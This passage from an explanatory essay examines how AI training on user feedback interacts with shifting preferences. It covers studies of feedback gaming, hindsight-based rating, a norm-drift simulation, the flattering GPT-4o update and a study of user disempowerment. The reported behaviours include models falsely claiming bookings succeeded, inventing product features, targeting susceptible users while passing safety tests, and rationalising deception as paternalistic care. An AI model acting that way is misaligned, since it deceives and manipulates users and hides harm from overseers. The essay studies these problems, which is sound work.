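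The political recommender behaved similarly, polarizing partisans and leaving the centrist alone. In both cases, the system could use the same information to personalize its service and to identify whom it could influence. Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible and a chatbot harms all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations can expect to find one bad example. After training with that share of susceptible users, the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

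Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never find out why the assistant had talked them out of the trip.

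When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Often it proposed to deceive users for their own good. This shows that a model can give a paternalistic explanation for behaviour that training rewarded only because it pleased the user, though the written reasoning may not reveal how the model chose its reply.

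Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from preference change. The model exploits faults in how people rate it, and the users need not want anything different afterwards. The conversations were also only one or two replies long. The researchers tried training over up to ten replies, but this was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow influence of the kind Alice's assistant had on her.

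It does show that changing when the user scores a reply would help in some cases but not others. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will lower their rating of the assistant that claimed to have booked one. But the therapy user already wants the drugs when the conversation begins, so scoring by their initial preferences would reward encouragement just as scoring by their current ones does.

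### Judging advice after seeing its results

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way of giving people the benefit of hindsight before they rate an assistant. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A person first gets advice from the assistant and then acts on it, for example by buying a television. Let s be the state of the world, such as whether the television has the resolution the person needs. Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, and θ what the person wants. EU(s, z; θ) is then the expected total reward, by θ, of what the person goes on to do. Liang and colleagues compare two ways of estimating it:

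Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s)

Here b is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, and P is the estimate from a separate world model that is not given the conversation. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making the person believe the television is better than it is. Lying can't raise the hindsight value in this way, even if the world model is inaccurate, because nothing the assistant writes affects P.

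The researchers trained language models to advise simulated customers in three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each setting, the customer can pick one of three options or none, and has preferences the assistant doesn't know. The assistant sees a description of every option, with a price and eight features, while the customer has to ask about the features.

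A customer who picks nothing scores 0, and one who picks an option that fails their requirement scores −1. A customer who picks a suitable option scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000 scores about 0.67.

A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome of the purchase and judged which of two conversations had served the customer better. It made this judgement either immediately or, in training with hindsight, after the outcome had been simulated. In the shopping setting, one model trained on immediate judgements earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. In one example, a model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither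 did. Training with hindsight gave a lower rating of 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18. They still scored 0.12 when the small model that gave the advice also simulated the outcomes, less accurately. In the restaurant and course settings too, training on immediate judgements raised satisfaction but lowered the value of what customers chose, while training with hindsight raised that value.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping models with 200 people, half using each model. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants asked the assistant questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

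| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, and a company relying on them would have slightly favored the worse model. The difference between the models appeared only after people learned what they had bought.

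This is good evidence for using later information, but it doesn't test later preferences, because the same θ appears in both formulas and the participants' requirements stayed fixed. Someone who needed an 8K television still needed one at the end, just as Fred still wanted the diamond after opening the wrong box.

Suppose instead that the assistant told the truth about a 4K television but persuaded the buyer that 8K was a waste of money. The buyer would keep the television and might rate the service highly both times, although the purchase scores −1 by the original requirement. Hindsight feedback would then reward the assistant for changing what the buyer wanted. Dismissing 8K could be good advice if the assistant was right, but the second rating would be just as high if it was wrong and the buyer never found out.

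Waiting longer before asking doesn't solve this. Liang and colleagues prove that if the person sees the results of N steps, leaving out everything later changes the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards vary by at most one point, this limit is 9 points at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20 and less than 0.05 at N = 50. But the proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed throughout, and a longer wait gives the assistant more time to change them.

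### Keeping up with preferences that drift

To reduce staleness, a developer can give recent judgements more weight than old ones. One simple way is to keep a running estimate M of what the person wants and move it part of the way towards each new observation V:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t).

With λ = 0.1, the latest observation gets 10% of the weight, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. If the person's preferences move by v at every step, the estimate stays v/λ behind them, or 10v in this case. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 2v.

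But a higher λ also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. If the preferences are constant and each answer contains an independent random error, the variance of the estimate settles at λ/(2 − λ) times that of a single answer, which is about 5% for λ = 0.1 and 33% for λ = 0.5. The best λ depends on how much of the variation in someone's answers is real change in their preferences, which the study of kidney allocation could not fully separate from noise.

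Favoring recent answers also gives no protection against manipulation, since Alice's latest answers are the ones her assistant has influenced most.

The population simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026, uses the same updating rule to study what happens when an outdated estimate influences the person in turn. It follows 1,000 people, each with their own assistant. Lists of 60 numbers represent each person's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the norms that would suit the person's social environment. At every step, people explore a little at random, move towards their neighbours' values, adapt to the norms and move towards their assistant's estimate of them. Without the exploration and the neighbours, the rule is

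V(t+1) = V(t) + w · (E(t) − V(t)) + α · (M(t) − V(t)).

E stands for the norms, w is how quickly the person adapts to them, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in this equation it measures the assistant's influence.

If the norms move by v at each step, the person's values end up behind them by

v · (α + λ) / (λ · w).

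With the simulation's default values (w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant's influence (20v). Raising λ to 0.5 would reduce the lag to 24v, because a more up-to-date estimate holds people back less.

The gap between the person's values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, no matter how strongly the assistant influences the person. A more influential assistant can therefore seem just as accurate, even though it leaves its user further behind the changing norms. The researchers call this a "trust trap", because people in the simulation use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values.

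The trap was most severe after a large, sudden change in norms. A population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new norms and kept using its assistants heavily. Recovery was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

In another version, the norms move towards what people currently value, so assistants that hold people back also slow down the society. If the norms follow people as quickly as people adapt to the norms, society changes at half the pace that outside events alone would set when the assistants have no influence, and at a third of that pace when α equals λ.

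The researchers suggest reducing an assistant's influence while its user is far from the norms. In their simulation, this freed people from their old values. But unless the assistant also updated its estimate faster, the estimate stayed near the old norms, and the assistant pulled people back toward them once its influence returned. A real assistant would also need a way to measure how far its user was from the right norms, which the paper does not offer.

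Lock-in occurs in this simulation because the researchers assumed that assistants pull people towards their past values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* explores the consequences of that assumption but doesn't test it on people. The simulation also gives people higher scores the closer they are to current norms, whatever they want. If a society became crueller, a person who kept their old values would score badly, and an assistant that helped them do so would count as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that holding on to older values could protect people in such a case.

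## What deployed systems optimize and what their users show

Companies rarely say whether their products serve people's initial, current or future preferences. But every training method takes its reward from particular people at a particular time, and whose reward it uses, and when, determines which objective the method most resembles. The table shows how Carroll and colleagues match common methods to objectives. They stress that each match depends on simplifications, including what counts as one step.

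| Training method | Closest objective | What the match assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Train a recommender on clicks over a whole session | Real-time-reward | A click shows what the user wants at that moment |
| Learn a reward function from a user once, then optimize it over long simulated conversations | Initial-reward | Giving the feedback doesn't change the user's preferences |
| Have the user rate a whole conversation when it ends | Final-reward | The user scores every reply by their view at the end |
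| Have the user rate each reply, and maximize the total over the conversation | Real-time-reward | Each rating reflects the user's preferences at that point |
| Have people compare single replies, and maximize approval of the next one | Myopic if a step is a reply, final-reward if a step is a word | For final-reward, people return to the same starting state before each reply |

The matches also require that the system's record of a user reveals their preference state, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers the kinds of people who will later use the system. A recommender with years of someone's viewing history comes closer to meeting the first condition than a chatbot that keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

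The person who scores the behaviour may not be the one who lives with its effects. Bob does both, but a company that pays people to compare replies separates the two roles. Training then directly rewards influence over the raters. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may also create incentives to influence users, but leave the question for later work.

### Written principles, automatic checks and memory

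This mapping dates from 2024, and training has since come to rely on more than people's ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report that developers often add training examples generated from written rules for the model's behaviour, although human feedback still plays a central part. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mixture of rewards that the company uses to train ChatGPT. They measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like them. In simplified form, the model maximizes

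w_1 · R_correct + w_2 · R_rules + w_3 · R_liked + …,

where the weights w_1, w_2 and so on set how much each reward counts.

A test of whether a program runs gives the same result whatever the user wants. A written rule such as "don't flatter" also stays the same throughout a conversation. These parts of the score therefore resemble a privileged reward function whose standard the developer chooses. A rule can still go out of date. And if the rule is "be helpful", somebody has to judge what helped, which again raises the question of whether to use the user's initial, current or future preferences.

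Memory also matters, because an assistant needs it to connect Alice's request for healthy meals with the burger she orders three months later. The assistant can use that memory to hold her to the old request, notice that she has changed, or learn what soothes her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that remembering a user's values might make an assistant less likely to distort them. OpenAI reports that memory has made flattery worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

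A model can remember a user for months without having a long horizon. A model trained only on approval of single replies gets no reward for satisfying what its user wants next month. But if the company then selects new versions by how many users are still subscribed after a year, memory may help the model find ways to keep them subscribed.

### YouTube and clickbait

Unlike a click count, YouTube's 2016 measure, predicted viewing time for the session, can penalize clickbait. Suppose 20% of users click on a video with a misleading title and watch for two minutes before leaving the site. Only 10% click on an accurately titled video, but they watch for thirty minutes. The misleading video gets twice as many clicks but produces 0.4 minutes of viewing per recommendation, compared with 3 minutes for the accurate one.

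YouTube explored longer horizons partly because of clickbait, according to a 2019 talk that Carroll and colleagues cite. A longer horizon doesn't protect against a video that makes people angry and keeps them watching. We can't infer from YouTube's motive how much clickbait the change removed or whether viewers' preferences changed.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company said the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

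OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A fuller explanation on May 2 adds that the update introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including changes to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

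For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 0.2 and the main signal 0.8, the honest reply scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.58. If each has a weight of 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, so training favors flattery. The order reverses once the weight on ratings passes 3/7, or about 0.43, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

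Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how they used the product. The results looked good, but these measures capture much the same short-term approval that the new reward encouraged, so they were poorly suited to detecting flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

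OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, and neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs ratings. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer may have to withdraw a model that pleased users in tests, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

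One remedy OpenAI announced was to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help where people eventually notice the harm, as buyers did in the experiment on advice and hindsight. But Alice's assistant was also trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it succeeded by soothing her.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of how an assistant may be affecting its users' judgement comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. Sharma and colleagues, who did most of their analysis there, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

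A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three things:

- Reality distortion potential, where the assistant could give someone false beliefs. A severe case is confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential, where someone hands moral judgements to the assistant. In a severe case, they might say that they trust only its ethical guidance.
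- Action distortion potential, where someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values. In a severe case, they do so across many parts of life.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. "Actualized" means the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

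| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | about 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The actualized rates amount to roughly 720 and 270 conversations. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

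The 8% figure is not a rate of harm, because someone who repeatedly asks whether they treated their partner fairly may be rated as handing over moral judgement even if the answers are wise. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who have great power over patients' choices but may use it as patients would want.

The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. The initial filter kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe, so it missed some of the cases the study was looking for. The researchers caution against treating the rates as precise.

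In most cases, users asked the assistant what to do or whether they were right, and usually accepted the answer without being pushed. Reality distortion most often came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already suspected, and it tended to grow as the conversation went on. This pattern is closer to an assistant that serves someone's current wishes and strengthens them in the process than to Bob's conversion, which starts with content he doesn't want.

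### What users' ratings reveal

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

When there were signs that distortion had occurred, ratings fell well below average for distorted actions and value judgements. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then wrote that the words weren't really theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most indicated that they still held those beliefs rather than expressing regret.

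These results fit the worry about letting a later self judge. Someone who regrets a message has learned how it turned out and can mark the conversation down, so scoring by later preferences would discourage that kind of harm. But it would reward the harm of convincing someone of a conspiracy, because that person then approves of the conversation, as influenced Bob would.

However, the low ratings don't establish that most people who act on an assistant's advice later think worse of it. The researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and it is not surprising that people who express regret also give low ratings.

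High ratings affect training only if developers use them, so the researchers tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of different sizes. Selecting from larger samples, which optimizes more strongly for the preference model's score, did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. This preference model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, so it seems to have avoided the bias in raw thumbs ratings without discouraging disempowering replies. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

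### What a single conversation leaves out

Suppose a hundred people send a message that Claude drafted, forty regret it, and ten return to the same conversation to say so. The study can count only those ten, so Sharma and colleagues think their actualized rates are probably too low. But the classifiers also produce false positives. For example, they flagged some people who made Claude call them "Master" as treating Claude as an authority.

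The larger gap is the lack of a comparison with what would have happened without Claude. A person who tells Claude that the neighbours are spying on them might have kept believing it anyway, or a friend might have talked them out of it. The transcript doesn't show which, so the rates don't measure how much Claude changed anyone. They also don't show what the person valued six months earlier, or whether a new belief lasted even a few days.

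The ratings have the same limitation. Each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the user would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The researchers found that disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations over the year, but this makes the rise hard to interpret. It occurred within high-risk topics too, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings.

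Experiments can isolate the effect of an assistant. In one that Sharma and colleagues cite, talking to a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a personal conflict. In another, writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed. Two randomized trials of sustained AI use found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. These studies support the idea that assistants can influence people, but they don't measure how often this happened in the 1.5 million conversations.

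### What developers say they are aiming for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The company says the document explains the reasons for its guidance because it hopes to instil good values. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi observes that the document will change over time. Between revisions, Anthropic sets the same standard for every user's assistant, however much the user changes.

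The disempowerment study is more specific about which preferences deserve protection, although it gives a research definition and not a rule for Claude. Sharma and colleagues define "values" as lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. An assistant that replaces someone's values with its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. This favors the commitments someone brings to a conversation, and later regret is evidence that the assistant led them away from those commitments. It would give Alice's concern for her health more weight than a craving.

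But Sharma and colleagues also say that people must discover their values for themselves. Alice might discover, while talking to her assistant, that she cares more about sharing meals with friends than about her diet. Under their definition, her new view would count as her own if she reached it herself, and as a distortion if the assistant had pressed it on her. The researchers' ratings can't reliably separate these cases, so they measure how much people delegate instead.

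OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on what users ask for. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in order of authority. OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the idea.

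This comes closest to re-planning, since the user's instructions can change as the user does. But authority can't settle Alice's case, because she is the user and made both requests. A separate rule has to determine whether the newer request replaces the older one.

The Model Spec also limits how far a model may adapt. A model can adjust its tone to the user without being asked, but it may depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to. This gives some protection against slowly drifting into telling people what they want to hear. Models should also prefer reversible actions where they can, which would have prevented Erin's ten spicy dinners.

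On long-term interests, OpenAI commits to optimizing for "user benefit", not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit the user. This rules out engagement as the sole objective but doesn't specify who judges the benefit or when, so it doesn't settle whether soothing Alice helped her.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and accepts that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update.
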